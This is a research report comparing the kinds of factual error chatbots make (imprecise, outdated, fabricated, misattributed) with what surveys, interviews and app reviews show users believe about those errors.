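# Do users' beliefs about chatbot errors match the errors chatbots make?

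## Kinds of wrong answer and what a user would have to know

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. Their answers are fluent and often right, but they can be wrong in different ways, and users have at least a vague idea of how and when this happens. To compare users' expectations with the errors chatbots make, we need to describe both using the same categories of error.

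Suppose a user asks how many people live in a certain city, and the statistics office's newest estimate is 347,200. A chatbot that answers "about 300,000" gives an imprecise answer, which is roughly right but too coarse, oversimplified or slightly off for the user's purpose. One that answers 318,500, the census count from ten years ago, gives an outdated answer, which was once true but no longer is. One that answers 352,900 and credits the figure to a nonexistent "Regional Demographic Outlook" gives a fabricated answer, which states a fact, quotation or source that never existed. Misattribution is similar to fabrication, but the answer credits a claim to a real source that does not contain it.

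| Answer | Kind | Check that exposes it | Check that it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About 300,000" | Imprecise | A source with the exact figure | A source that rounds in the same way |
| "318,500" | Outdated | A newer source | The old census, which confirms it to the last digit |
| "352,900, from the Regional Demographic Outlook" | Fabricated | A search for the report in its supposed publisher's catalogue | A glance at the current estimate, which is close |
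| "352,900, from the census report" | Misattributed | Opening the report and looking for the figure | A search that shows only that the report exists |

The invented figure happens to be the closest to the truth. It is off by less than 2 percent, while the old count is off by about 8 percent and the round number by nearly 14. A user who compares every answer with a good current source and accepts small differences would therefore keep the invented figure and reject the harmless approximation. The checks also differ in what they require of the user. Looking for a newer source helps only someone who suspects that the fact has changed. Showing that a report does not exist is hard, because a failed web search makes that likely but not certain.

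Whether an answer is too imprecise depends on its use. "About 300,000" is good enough for conversation but not for planning school places. Research on model errors tends to leave such answers aside. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of that research, lists ambiguous and incomplete answers as problems separate from "hallucination", the common umbrella word for false model output. In one of its examples, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "the capital of a European country". In another, the instructions for changing a tyre stop after two of the four steps. Neither answer contains a false statement, so a test that counts false statements will miss them, though a user who complains of bad answers may well mean cases like these.

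One answer can contain more than one kind of error. Suppose the chatbot gives an outdated figure, 318,500, as today's population and cites a fabricated source, a municipal yearbook for 2026. A user who can't find the yearbook will probably conclude that the number was made up too, although it is only out of date. If the user finds the newer estimate first, they will correct the number but may keep citing the yearbook. It is therefore safer to classify each claim than the whole answer. Some claims are still hard to classify. In a slow-growing city, for example, a two-year-old figure is off by so little that "outdated" and "imprecise" describe it equally well.

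### How a model answers

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, explain how a chatbot produces an answer. Software turns text into numerical units called tokens. In training, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text until it can rank which tokens are most likely to follow a given sequence. Further training on human feedback makes the answers more useful and more accurate. When a user types a question, the chatbot generates a probable continuation, and for variety it sometimes picks at random among the most likely tokens instead of taking the top one.

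That procedure does not include looking up a city's population in a file. The chatbot will probably give the right figure if the training text repeated it often, but it can give a plausible figure in the same even tone when the text hardly mentioned the city. Pantsar and Fabry conclude that a system of this design works most of the time but is bound to make factual mistakes where some piece of content fits badly with the general patterns. Zhang and colleagues point out that training text collected from the web also includes a good deal of outdated or fabricated material.

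Training text also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which it contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for the company's current Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists April 30, 2026. These models have little or no text about anything that changed later unless they receive it from another source.

A single date doesn't fully describe a model's knowledge cutoff, and Anthropic publishes two. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) page defines a "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and lists the end of the training data separately. For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, while *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Anthropic's help page for users, gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. The training data therefore covers May 2025, but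 the model's knowledge of that month may be less extensive and reliable.

Asking the chatbot for its own cutoff does not help much either. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models with 1,713 questions about news events from the previous five years and looked for the event dates after which the answers got worse. For xAI's Grok-4, the drop came close to the developer's declared cutoff of November 2024, but the model gave November 2023 when asked. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the declared cutoff was July 2024, the measured drop was in September 2023, and the model's own answer was September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, one in February 2023 and a steeper one in December 2024, so its knowledge was already weaker for events in the nearly two years before the second drop. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and their dates may well be more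 consistent, but a user cannot tell from the chat window whether they are.

### What retrieval adds

Retrieval fills part of the gap by fetching documents, usually through web search, and adding their text to the user's question. The model then generates its answer from both. A chatbot that finds the statistics office's page can give 347,200 even though its training ended before the estimate came out.

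This works only if the chatbot searches the web, which it does not always do. Anthropic's *System prompts* page mentions chats that run with web search turned off. Pęzik and colleagues warn that even where search is available, a model may fail to detect that a question depends on the date, or the search may return incomplete results. In their example, they asked Meta's Llama 3.1 whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The question did not mention a date. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and expressed no uncertainty, although the EU had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, some months after the model's probable cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues treat the answer as outdated, which is fair for a reader in Poland. But an EU limit does not replace an American one, so the same answer may describe the rule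 in force for a reader in Ohio.

Retrieval also brings citations, but a link to a real page can still fail to support the sentence beside it. Sometimes the page supports the sentence but is itself wrong. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recalls that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Checking that the source existed and contained the claim would not have caught the error, so a user would have had to judge whether the source was reliable. The answer is fabricated by the definition above, since it presents something that was never true as fact, although a person made up the story.

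### Symptom and cause

With the right check, a user can spot an outdated figure, a wrong name or a reference that leads nowhere, but cannot see whether the cause lies in the training text, the model or the search step. The evidence is against each kind of error having its own cause.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, asked six open models to name the heads of government, football coaches, company chairs and owners of firms in given years. One of the models was Llama-2, whose training text ends in September 2022. For the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it gave Tuchel, a former coach. For the coach of the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, it gave Bilić, whom the records never list as the club's coach. Both posts changed hands after the training text ended, but the first answer is outdated and the second is fabricated. For the owner of the computer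 maker Dynabook in 2020, the model gave Toshiba, when the right answer was Sharp. The user again sees an outdated answer, but the cutoff cannot explain it, because the training text continued for two more years.

The user's check follows the symptom: a newer source corrects Toshiba and Tuchel alike. The developer's repair follows the cause, and fresher training text would help with Tuchel and do little for Toshiba. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, accordingly keeps two lists, with fabricated entities and "temporal disorientation" among the manifestations and outdated training data among the causes. (Other researchers sort errors by whether the training text held the right fact, which is a classification by cause.)

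People use the word "hallucination" both for any false output, which is a symptom, and for a supposed event inside the model, in which it "made something up". An outdated answer is a hallucination in the first sense but not the second. According to Elbadry and colleagues, existing classifications use "factual fabrication" both for answers that name a past office-holder and for answers that name an invented one, although the two leave different traces inside the model.

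### The dispute over "hallucination"

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text. In work on summaries it came to mean anything the source document does not support, even if it is true. Later it spread to false statements in general. The same answer can therefore be a hallucination in one sense but not in another. If a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a model asked where Holmes lives might answer that a fictional character has no real address. A researcher on summaries would count that answer as a hallucination because the passage does not support it, while a researcher on factual questions would not, because it is true.

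Liu and colleagues propose that an output hallucinates when at least one of its claims is false by a stated standard of truth, together with a rule for settling conflicts between sources. Under this definition people have to name the standard, which is useful because the word "hallucination" alone doesn't settle whether an outdated answer counts as one. The answer "318,500" is a hallucination if judged by the facts today, but correct if judged by the facts at the time of the old census.

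Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for a narrower definition of hallucination as a wrong answer given without any expression of doubt. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, though only four had done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues then divide confident errors into two kinds by rephrasing the question about ten times. If the right answer ever appears, they call the error a semantic illusion, and if it never does, a confabulation. This test can help a developer decide whether better prompts will help, but it does not separate outdated answers from invented ones. The paper names the knowledge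 cutoff as one source of confabulation, so the Tuchel and Bilić answers would both be confabulations if no rephrasing corrected either of them.

Pantsar and Fabry would drop the word "hallucination". They argue that psychologists and philosophers disagree about what a hallucination is, so the metaphor explains one unclear thing by another. They add that hallucinations are conscious experiences, which there is no evidence chatbots have, and that hallucination belongs to perception, whereas a chatbot's mistakes arise in producing language. They reject "confabulation" on similar grounds. They also reject "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech indifferent to the truth, which Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* uses. For a user checking an answer, though, the range of errors a term covers matters more than whether the metaphor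 is apt. "Bullshit" may better describe how the text is produced, but it applies equally to the old census count and the non-existent report, so it doesn't help the user decide which check to run.

### What a match would consist of

Pantsar and Fabry note that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 uses the word "hallucination" but concedes in a footnote that it may lead to "incorrect mental models of how the model learns". A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, used to predict what it will do. Researchers use the term "folk theory" for a lay explanation, shared among users, of how a system works and why it errs. For this report, users' predictions matter more than whether the picture behind them is true. Someone who pictures a chatbot as a reference library that has added nothing since last June is wrong about the mechanism, since the chatbot has no books to consult,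 but will still watch for outdated figures. The same picture gives them no reason to expect the chatbot to invent a report.

There is less research than one might expect on how users perceive hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes a rating scale for users, observes that technical work now defines hallucination and measures its frequency precisely, but has largely not measured how users perceive it.

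A user's mental model of a chatbot's errors can be accurate in one respect and wrong in another. The most general test is whether the user expects roughly the right error shares, meaning the fraction of all wrong answers that belong to each kind. Someone who believes that most wrong answers are invented, when most are out of date, will spend their effort tracking down sources and neglect to check their dates. The right shares vary with the model, the questions people ask it and whether it searched the web, so nobody can learn them once and for all.

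A user can know how common each kind of error is without knowing which kind to expect from a particular question. The next test is therefore whether the user can predict the likely kind of error before seeing the answer. For example, an answer about who holds an office may be outdated, and a request for references on an obscure subject may produce fabricated ones. A user who can predict this can decide in advance how to check the answer.

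Recognition tests whether a user who sees an answer that is wrong, or may be wrong, can tell what kind of error it is. Wording such as "about" or "as of 2016" may help, but a figure like "318,500" doesn't show how old it is, and an invented title looks like a real one.

A user can know how common each kind of error is and still be bad at identifying individual errors. Suppose that of 100 wrong answers, 50 are imprecise, 30 outdated and 20 fabricated, and that a user knows these shares exactly but cannot tell which answers are which. If the user assigns the three labels at random in those proportions, the expected number of correct labels is 50 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.2, or 38. A user who called every error imprecise would label 50 correctly, but would never check whether a cited report exists.

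## Surveys of what people believe about chatbot answers and errors

Most polls about chatbots measure whether people trust them, which reveals little about the errors people expect. A few cover what people think happens when a chatbot answers a question, or which kinds of wrong answers they have encountered. These polls reveal more about users' mental models, but hardly any distinguish outdated answers from invented ones.

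### The database picture

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is doing when it responds to a question. They released the full dataset, which the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses. Forty-five percent of respondents said the system looks up the exact answer in a database. Twenty-eight percent said it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, the only one of the four options that describes how a language model produces text. Twenty-one percent said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent said a person in the background writes each answer.

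Experience with chatbots made almost no difference. Among regular users, 44 percent chose the database and 27 percent chose prediction. Some students hold the same belief, according to *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026).

The belief that chatbots retrieve answers from a database has some basis, since a chatbot that searches the web does look things up, but many answers involve no search. Someone who thinks every answer is a stored record will be prepared for some errors but not others.

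| What people think a chatbot does | Share choosing it | Wrong answers they would expect | Wrong answers they would have no reason to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Outdated entries, typing errors, gaps | Invented facts and sources |
| Guesses the next words from learned patterns | 28% | Invented facts and sources | Outdated facts, unless they also know that training stops at some date |
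| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Stock answers too general for the question, old scripts | Invented facts and sources |
| Passes the question to a person | 6% | Ordinary human mistakes | A long, fluent answer from someone who knows nothing about the subject |

In the previous section's city example, a user who thinks of the chatbot as a database can explain the answer 318,500, the old census count, by assuming that nobody has updated the entry. That belief doesn't explain the nonexistent "Regional Demographic Outlook". A database returns only what someone has stored in it, so the user would expect any report the chatbot names to exist. The belief is most misleading on obscure subjects. A real database has gaps there and would return nothing, so a full answer looks like evidence that the entry exists, but a language model can write an equally full answer from very little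 training text.

### Knowing that chatbots make things up

People don't necessarily draw these conclusions. In the same survey, 51 percent correctly chose "makes things up" as the meaning of "hallucination". Since only 28 percent had chosen prediction, at least 23 percent of the sample knew that chatbots make things up but believed that they use a database, a script or a human writer. Many people have evidently learned that chatbots make things up without changing their idea of how chatbots produce answers.

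Of those who got the meaning wrong, most thought either that the AI creates images in its mind (21 percent of the sample) or that too many questions have overwhelmed it (18 percent). Users again did no better than non-users. 49 percent of users and 52 percent of non-users answered correctly, a difference smaller than the sampling error, which is 3.2 points for the whole sample and larger for any subgroup. Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. If the question had four options, like the one about what the system is doing, and everyone who didn't know picked one at random, only about 35 percent knew the answer.

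That estimate is close to what people say about themselves. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults whether they agreed with eight statements about hallucination, and reported the results in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. About 40 percent agreed that they know what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating. More, 53 percent, said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, so testing whether people know the word underestimates how many know the problem from experience.

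In the same survey, only 9 percent agreed and 68 percent disagreed with a statement close to the database picture: "If AI is connected to the internet, it will never make things up". A weaker form of the belief may be more common, since people who reject "never" may still find an internet connection reassuring. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes a respondent who doesn't check answers and trusts the AI "because it has access to the entire internet". Another said they never check because the responses come from existing data on the web.

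People were less certain about when AI invents things than about whether it does. Three in four agreed that even a definitive answer might be wrong, and 20 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. When Eom and colleagues suggested that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way, 15 percent agreed and 36 percent took no side. For the claim that a well-written prompt always gets the truth, the figures were 18 and 31 percent. So about half the sample did not reject each of these false rules, which matters for anyone trying to predict which answers need a check. (The statement that a definitive answer "might" be wrong is also very hard to deny, so the high agreement with it shows little.)

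### The errors users remember

In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (October 2025), Zhan, Xu and colleagues asked 220 ChatGPT users in the UK and the US directly about kinds of wrong answer. Respondents could choose more than one kind from a list. The title refers to a theory of "banal" deception, in which a technology unintentionally misleads people because its design plays on their habits of thought. The researchers counted false, inaccurate and misleading answers as deceptive in this sense.

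| Option in the survey | People choosing it | Share of the 220 | Nearest term in this report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversimplification | 118 | 53.6% | Imprecise |
| Outdated information | 104 | 47.3% | Outdated |
| Factual inaccuracies | 87 | 39.5% | Could be any kind |
| Misleading implications | 59 | 26.8% | No single equivalent |
| Fabricated stories | 36 | 16.4% | Fabricated |

The paper's chart shows 104 people (47.27 percent) for outdated information, but the text gives 42.27 percent, which would be 93 people. The chart's figure is probably right because its count and percentage match. Outdated information ranks second either way.

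Invention came last among the named kinds of error, even though most public discussion of chatbot errors is about it. The 16 percent is a share of respondents, and estimating a share of wrong answers from it would take further assumptions. Zhan and colleagues surveyed only people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had already encountered deceptive answers, so the figure doesn't represent ordinary users, and the survey can't show how many users encounter errors. Most respondents were not heavy users, since 61 percent used ChatGPT just once a week. Half had encountered deceptive answers while doing research, by far the most common setting, and 30 percent in education.

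The survey's list of options probably lowered the figure for invention. Zhan and colleagues based the list on earlier work on misinformation and fake news, where fabricated stories are typical. A user who received a reference to a nonexistent article might not think of it as a "story" and might choose "factual inaccuracies" instead. Someone who learned that an answer was wrong but not why would also have to choose "factual inaccuracies". The survey had a space for describing other cases, but very few people chose "others".

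Zhan and colleagues then interviewed 12 of the respondents for about half an hour each. The interviews show that the choice of labels affects which errors are counted as fabrication. One interviewee had asked for papers and reported that "one paper didn't exist, one had wrong year". The researchers classified this as partially incorrect information, a category that was missing from the survey and that they call a newly identified, prevalent error. Another interviewee said that ChatGPT "sometimes makes stuff up about current events", which they classified as outdated information. By the definitions used here, the first case includes a fabricated source and the second is fabrication caused by a knowledge cutoff. If survey respondents classified their experiences in the same way, the larger categories include some fabrications.

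Answers that mixed correct and false information troubled the interviewees most. A marketing manager had asked for a list of current thought leaders in marketing and received the names of some real people and some people who did not exist. Eight of the 12 interviewees said that such partly correct answers make it extremely difficult to tell what is true.

Only six of them offered an explanation for the wrong answers. Three thought that ChatGPT tries to give a response that sounds right whatever the question. One suspected that it misreads words in the prompt, and another that the training data contain errors. Four interviewees described ChatGPT elsewhere in the conversation as a tool for mining or scraping large stores of internet data. The marketing manager was one of these four and also one of the three who thought it tries to sound right. So at least one person thought that ChatGPT draws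 on stored information and also expected it to make things up, as many of the Searchlight respondents must have done.

The interviews took place in January and February 2024, after the survey, so the answers describe ChatGPT as it was almost three years ago. One interviewee complained that it had no information after 2021, a complaint that later training cutoffs and web search should have made rarer. The order of the kinds may also have changed since, and Zhan and colleagues warn that their findings could become outdated.

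### What newer surveys ask about kinds of error

Kelley and colleagues, from Google and the Ad Council's research institute, asked 1,503 American adults in May 2025 how often generative AI makes five kinds of mistake: getting facts wrong, saying things experts wouldn't agree with, making up things that don't exist, not following instructions, and making typing or grammatical errors. For each kind, a majority said it happens at least sometimes. Twenty-one percent thought AI often gets facts wrong, and the same share thought it often says things experts wouldn't agree with. People were most doubtful about typing and grammatical errors, which 30 percent thought never happen.

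This sample is better than Zhan and colleagues' because it represents all adults and isn't limited to people who had encountered a bad answer. The survey also measures frequency, which is closer to an expected error share. But the kinds of error overlap, since a made-up fact is also a wrong fact, and the list has no entry for outdated answers. A respondent who had noticed an old figure could report it only as a fact the AI got wrong. When Kelley and colleagues asked people to explain in their own words why they check answers, a few mentioned making sure the information is current.

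Surveys can also ask how much each kind of error matters to people. Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, a British study, found that 84 percent of people would trust an AI summary much less if it got a fact wrong. The figure was 81 percent for opinion presented as fact, 76 percent for sourcing and attribution errors, and 73 percent for an opinion the AI had introduced. These figures are close, which suggests that people regard all such errors as serious. They don't show which error people expect, and "factual error" again covers both outdated and invented information.

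Knowledge cutoffs are largely missing from this research. They appear in neither the eight statements by Eom and colleagues nor the questions that Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) published from its February 2026 survey, although people who write guidance for the public do mention them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) quotes a warning from the academic publisher SAGE that some models may have training data only up to a specific year. The paper objects that such guidance makes gaps in an answer look like a simple result of the cutoff, when a chatbot may also retrieve current pages. A useful survey question would therefore have to test whether people know about the cutoff and whether they can tell when a chatbot has searched. Someone who knew only about the cutoff might distrust a figure that the chatbot had just taken from the statistics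 office.

### General trust

The larger polls of 2026 measure trust in AI information as a whole. Their results seem to contradict each other because the questions are worded differently. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults by telephone in March. Twenty-seven percent thought they could trust AI information hardly ever, 49 percent only some of the time, 18 percent most of the time, and 3 percent almost all of the time. The pollsters combine the first two groups to report that 76 percent have little trust.

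The research organisation NORC polled 1,090 American adults in November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). It found that 5 percent had a lot of trust in AI information and 45 percent had some, and it counts both groups, half the public, as trusting. In Quinnipiac University's poll, nearly the same share (49 percent) gave the middle answer, but Quinnipiac grouped them with the distrustful.

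British figures vary just as much. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults, in which 63 to 70 percent trusted chatbots at least somewhat on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters. In the Ipsos study, just over a third of UK adults trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. "At least somewhat" is an easier standard to meet, and the samples probably differ too. Enock and Margetts recruited from an online panel, and 93 percent of their respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58 percent nationally in 2026 according to another survey they cite.

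People who use AI more often are much more likely to trust it. NORC found that 20 percent of people who never use AI in their personal lives have at least some trust in it, compared with 80 percent of those who use it daily. Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in a survey of 5,119 American adults, 49 percent of whom used chatbots. Fifty-eight percent of users said that chatbots make them better informed, and 10 percent said that chatbots make them less informed. Among non-users, 45 percent said that distrust of the information's accuracy was a major reason for not using chatbots.

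The surveys give little evidence that regular users have learned which answers to rely on. In the Searchlight data, users knew no more than non-users about how chatbots work or what a hallucination is. Kelley and colleagues found that use had no statistically detectable effect on whether people think AI often makes mistakes, but people who called themselves very familiar with the technology had 2.6 times the odds of thinking so compared with people who were not familiar with it. Part of the link between trust and use must also come from trust affecting use, because people who distrust chatbots have less reason to keep using them.

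These trust figures don't show what kinds of errors people expect. One person who trusts AI "only some of the time" may have learned that it is unreliable on recent events, another may have learned that it invents references, and a third may distrust technology companies. All three would give the pollster the same answer, but only the first would think to check whether a chatbot's answer is out of date.

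### What people say and what they do

Quinnipiac University's pollsters found that 51 percent of Americans use AI to research topics they are curious about, but only 21 percent trust its information most of the time. People can use a source they doubt if little depends on the answer or if they check it afterwards, so these findings need not be the "striking contradiction" the pollsters call them. Kelley and colleagues heard both explanations, including from a respondent who used AI mainly for entertainment and saw no need to verify anything.

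It is harder to establish whether people really check chatbot answers. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer, 75 percent said that they check results at least sometimes and 13 percent that they always do. Among the users Zhan and colleagues surveyed, 9 percent said that they always checked and 44 percent that they did so occasionally. For its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the Reuters Institute asked people in six countries how often they click the links in AI-generated search answers. Of those who had seen such answers, 33 percent said that they always or often click and 28 percent that they rarely or never do. The institute cautions that some people's actual behaviour may differ from what they report.

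Survey respondents can also truthfully say they check a chatbot's answers while using a method that would never expose a fabricated source. Of the people who described their habits to Kelley and colleagues, a quarter compared answers with other sources, but others reread the text for tone or grammar. Eleven percent checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Someone relying on that habit would catch an absurd population figure but miss both 318,500 and the invented 352,900, since neither looks wrong.

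Surveys can record only the errors that people noticed and remember, and some errors are easier to notice than others. Users are often dissatisfied with an oversimplified answer at once, and an outdated fact may conflict with recent news, but a plausible fabrication gives no sign that it is wrong. This may partly explain why there were 118 reports of oversimplification and only 36 of fabrication. The 22 percent who told Eom and colleagues that they had not seen a convincing wrong answer may include people who received such answers and believed them all.

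A stated belief may not guide behaviour. A respondent who had never thought about how chatbots work could choose the database option because it was the most familiar of the four phrases, and then treat answers the same way as someone who chose prediction. Surveys of what people did after encountering an error can also undercount those who quit. In the survey by Zhan and colleagues, 54 percent kept using ChatGPT as before, 39 percent used it less and 7 percent stopped, but the screening excluded anyone who had given it up more than six months earlier.

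Even a detailed interview may not show whether a person's beliefs about chatbot errors are accurate. Zhan and colleagues interviewed 12 people, and only one, a solicitor, claimed to check almost every response in detail. But the solicitor also admitted to feeling "incompetent" on unfamiliar subjects and to accepting ChatGPT's answers there as the truth.

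## Interviews, reviews and chat logs: how users explain errors

A multiple-choice survey limits people to the explanations its writers thought of. Open questions, reviews and chat logs show that people combine explanations that a survey would treat as alternatives. Researchers who sort this material rarely make a category for outdated answers, so there is much more evidence about invented answers than about outdated ones.

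### Explanations people give when asked

For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 senior computer engineering students in autumn 2025 to describe hallucinations they had seen and explain how they recognise hallucinations and why they happen. Of the 87 comments about what was wrong with an answer, nearly a quarter concerned false or nonexistent sources. This was the largest group, followed by other fabricated information. A further 14 percent concerned answers that were incomplete, too general or irrelevant, a group that overlaps with imprecise answers.

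One student who commented on sources had asked for a journal paper and received a document shared by students, which was the wrong kind of source but apparently not fabricated. None of the seven groups covers outdated answers. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that sources and invented facts lead the list because students can check them easily, whereas noticing flawed reasoning takes expertise.

Fifty-two students tried to explain why hallucinations happen. Most blamed the way the model generates text, and over 40 percent of those comments mentioned statistical prediction. These answers look better than those in the national survey, in which 28 percent chose prediction, but the students filled in an unsupervised online form under their own names. One mentioned having done some research, so a few students may have just looked up their explanations.

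Even in this group, some students thought that models look up answers in a database. One wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data that they learned". According to Shoufan and Esmaeil, students who believe this often assume that the model invents something plausible when it finds no entry. That would explain why so many people in the national survey knew that chatbots make things up but didn't choose prediction as the way they work.

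Under this version of the database theory, chatbots do fabricate answers, but only on subjects the database lacks, so a student who believes it would check a reference on an obscure subject and trust one on a famous subject. Shoufan and Esmaeil object that models can also get facts wrong when the training text covers them well. Twenty comments blamed the training data, half citing gaps and the rest citing errors or bias. The age of the data was not a separate category.

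*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study where laypeople's theories about chatbots come from. People form these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The theories then shape how they use the chatbot. Each of these sources could mislead someone about a particular kind of error. For instance, a person who takes "learning" literally might suppose that the chatbot keeps up with the news, and so not expect outdated answers.

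Folk theories don't always come from ignorance. *Six misconceptions about large language models* uses "folk" to describe an explanation's informal style and notes that researchers, too, can hold informal and technical accounts side by side. So an engineer can describe next-word prediction correctly and still ask a chatbot where it "found" a fact.

Some people explain errors by attributing a mind to the chatbot. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite a 2025 study by Rapp and colleagues, which found that novices often took nonsensical answers as a sign of independent behaviour instead of a mistake, and that some found them unsettling. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants explaining manipulative chatbot behaviour also reasoned about the chatbot as if it were human, even while recognising that it was a statistical system. Their explanations affected whether they blamed the chatbot, its designers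 or themselves. The study shows that people attribute motives to chatbots, but because it concerned manipulation, it doesn't show how often they do so when a chatbot gets a fact wrong.

### Trust after an error

Encounters with hallucinations do not always reduce people's trust in chatbots. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 49 percent said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a slight loss of trust and 31 percent a significant loss.

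Respondents could truthfully report unchanged trust whether their trust was high or low to begin with. One put their trust at 90 to 95 percent because the answers were usually very good, while another had been sceptical from the start. The figure for significant loss of trust is hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that the questionnaire itself showed an example of a hallucination. At least two people seem to have lost trust on seeing it, including one who wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure.

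Ryser and colleagues conclude that users calibrate their trust to the situation. Calibration usually means that confidence matches the actual rate of being right, but the survey did not measure how often the answers were right. Respondents described adjusting their trust to the stakes. One trusted the information "100%" if it was acceptable to be wrong, but only 70 to 80 percent if it had to be correct. Lower stakes do not make an answer more likely to be true, so this person was probably describing a willingness to rely on the answer.

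Of the respondents, 38 percent said that they always verify the chatbot's answers, 51 percent that they do so selectively and 11 percent that they never do. Some who claimed to verify everything also admitted to relying uncritically on the chatbot's summaries. A quarter of the respondents decided whether to check according to what was at stake. This is sensible, but it doesn't help them decide how to check. A person writing a university essay, for example, may verify everything and still compare an old figure with an equally old source.

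Most respondents knew about hallucinations, and 68 percent believed they had encountered one. More than half of that group recognised it by the poor quality of the content, such as inconsistent answers. The students relied on similar signs. Slightly under half of their comments about their impressions of answers described them as illogical, inconsistent or unexpected, and nearly a fifth mentioned answers that were too long, too general or off topic. These signs can reveal an imprecise answer, but a well-written reference to a nonexistent article has none of them.

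### Reviews and forum posts

People write app reviews without a researcher prompting them. For *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) collected 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps from 2022 to 2024. Filtering for words about AI left about 350,000 reviews, and filtering for words about errors left about 20,000. Two researchers then read 1,000 of these and confirmed 350 reports of hallucination.

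Factual errors account for 38 percent of the 350, nonsensical or irrelevant output for 25 percent and fabricated information for 15 percent. The other four categories are self-contradiction, departures from the chatbot's assigned role, malformed images and endless repetition. In one case of fabrication, a recipe app invented a spice called "solar-salt".

None of the seven categories is specifically for outdated answers. Factual incorrectness covers anything verifiably false, so it would include an old address or product specification, along with one app's claim that Paris is the capital of England. The search terms may have excluded some complaints about outdated answers before the reviews were categorized. The published list includes "wrong info", "made up" and "makes no sense", but no term for old information, so the search could have missed a review that said an app's prices were two years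 old without calling them wrong.

The 15 percent figure for fabrication is also hard to apply to chatbots. Only 75 of the 350 reports came from general chatbots, while 120 came from apps classed as generative AI tools. One of the published examples of "fabricated information" is a picture of a dog with five legs, although malformed images have their own category. The figure is therefore not the share of invented facts in chatbot answers, and complaints don't measure error rates in any case.

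Massenon and colleagues estimate that 1.75 percent of the 20,000 filtered reviews report a hallucination. They divided the 350 confirmed reports by 20,000, but they had read only 1,000 of the reviews. The estimate is therefore correct only if none of the 19,000 unread reviews reported a hallucination.

| Assumption about the 19,000 unread reviews | Hallucination reports among the 20,000 | Share |
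|---|---|---|
| They contain none | 350 | 1.75% |
| They contain as many per thousand as the reviews that the researchers read | 7,000 | 35% |

The right figure depends on how the researchers chose the 1,000 reviews, which the paper describes in two incompatible ways. In one, they drew a random sample from each app category, which would support an estimate near 35 percent. In the other, they took the reviews that an algorithm ranked as most likely to report a hallucination, which would put the share between 1.75 and 35 percent. The paper also states that 65 percent of the reviews the algorithm prioritised were confirmed reports, which does not fit 350 out of 1,000. The 1.75 percent is best read as a minimum for the filtered reviews.

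Research on forum posts also relies on broad categories. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, used a language model to classify Reddit discussions of seven chatbots from November 2022 to June 2025. About 58 percent of the reported risks fell under "valid and reliable", one of seven categories in a US government framework. This category combines invented sources with overconfident answers, inconsistent performance and misunderstood requests. The result shows that users care most about whether the chatbot works, but not which kind of wrong answer troubles them.

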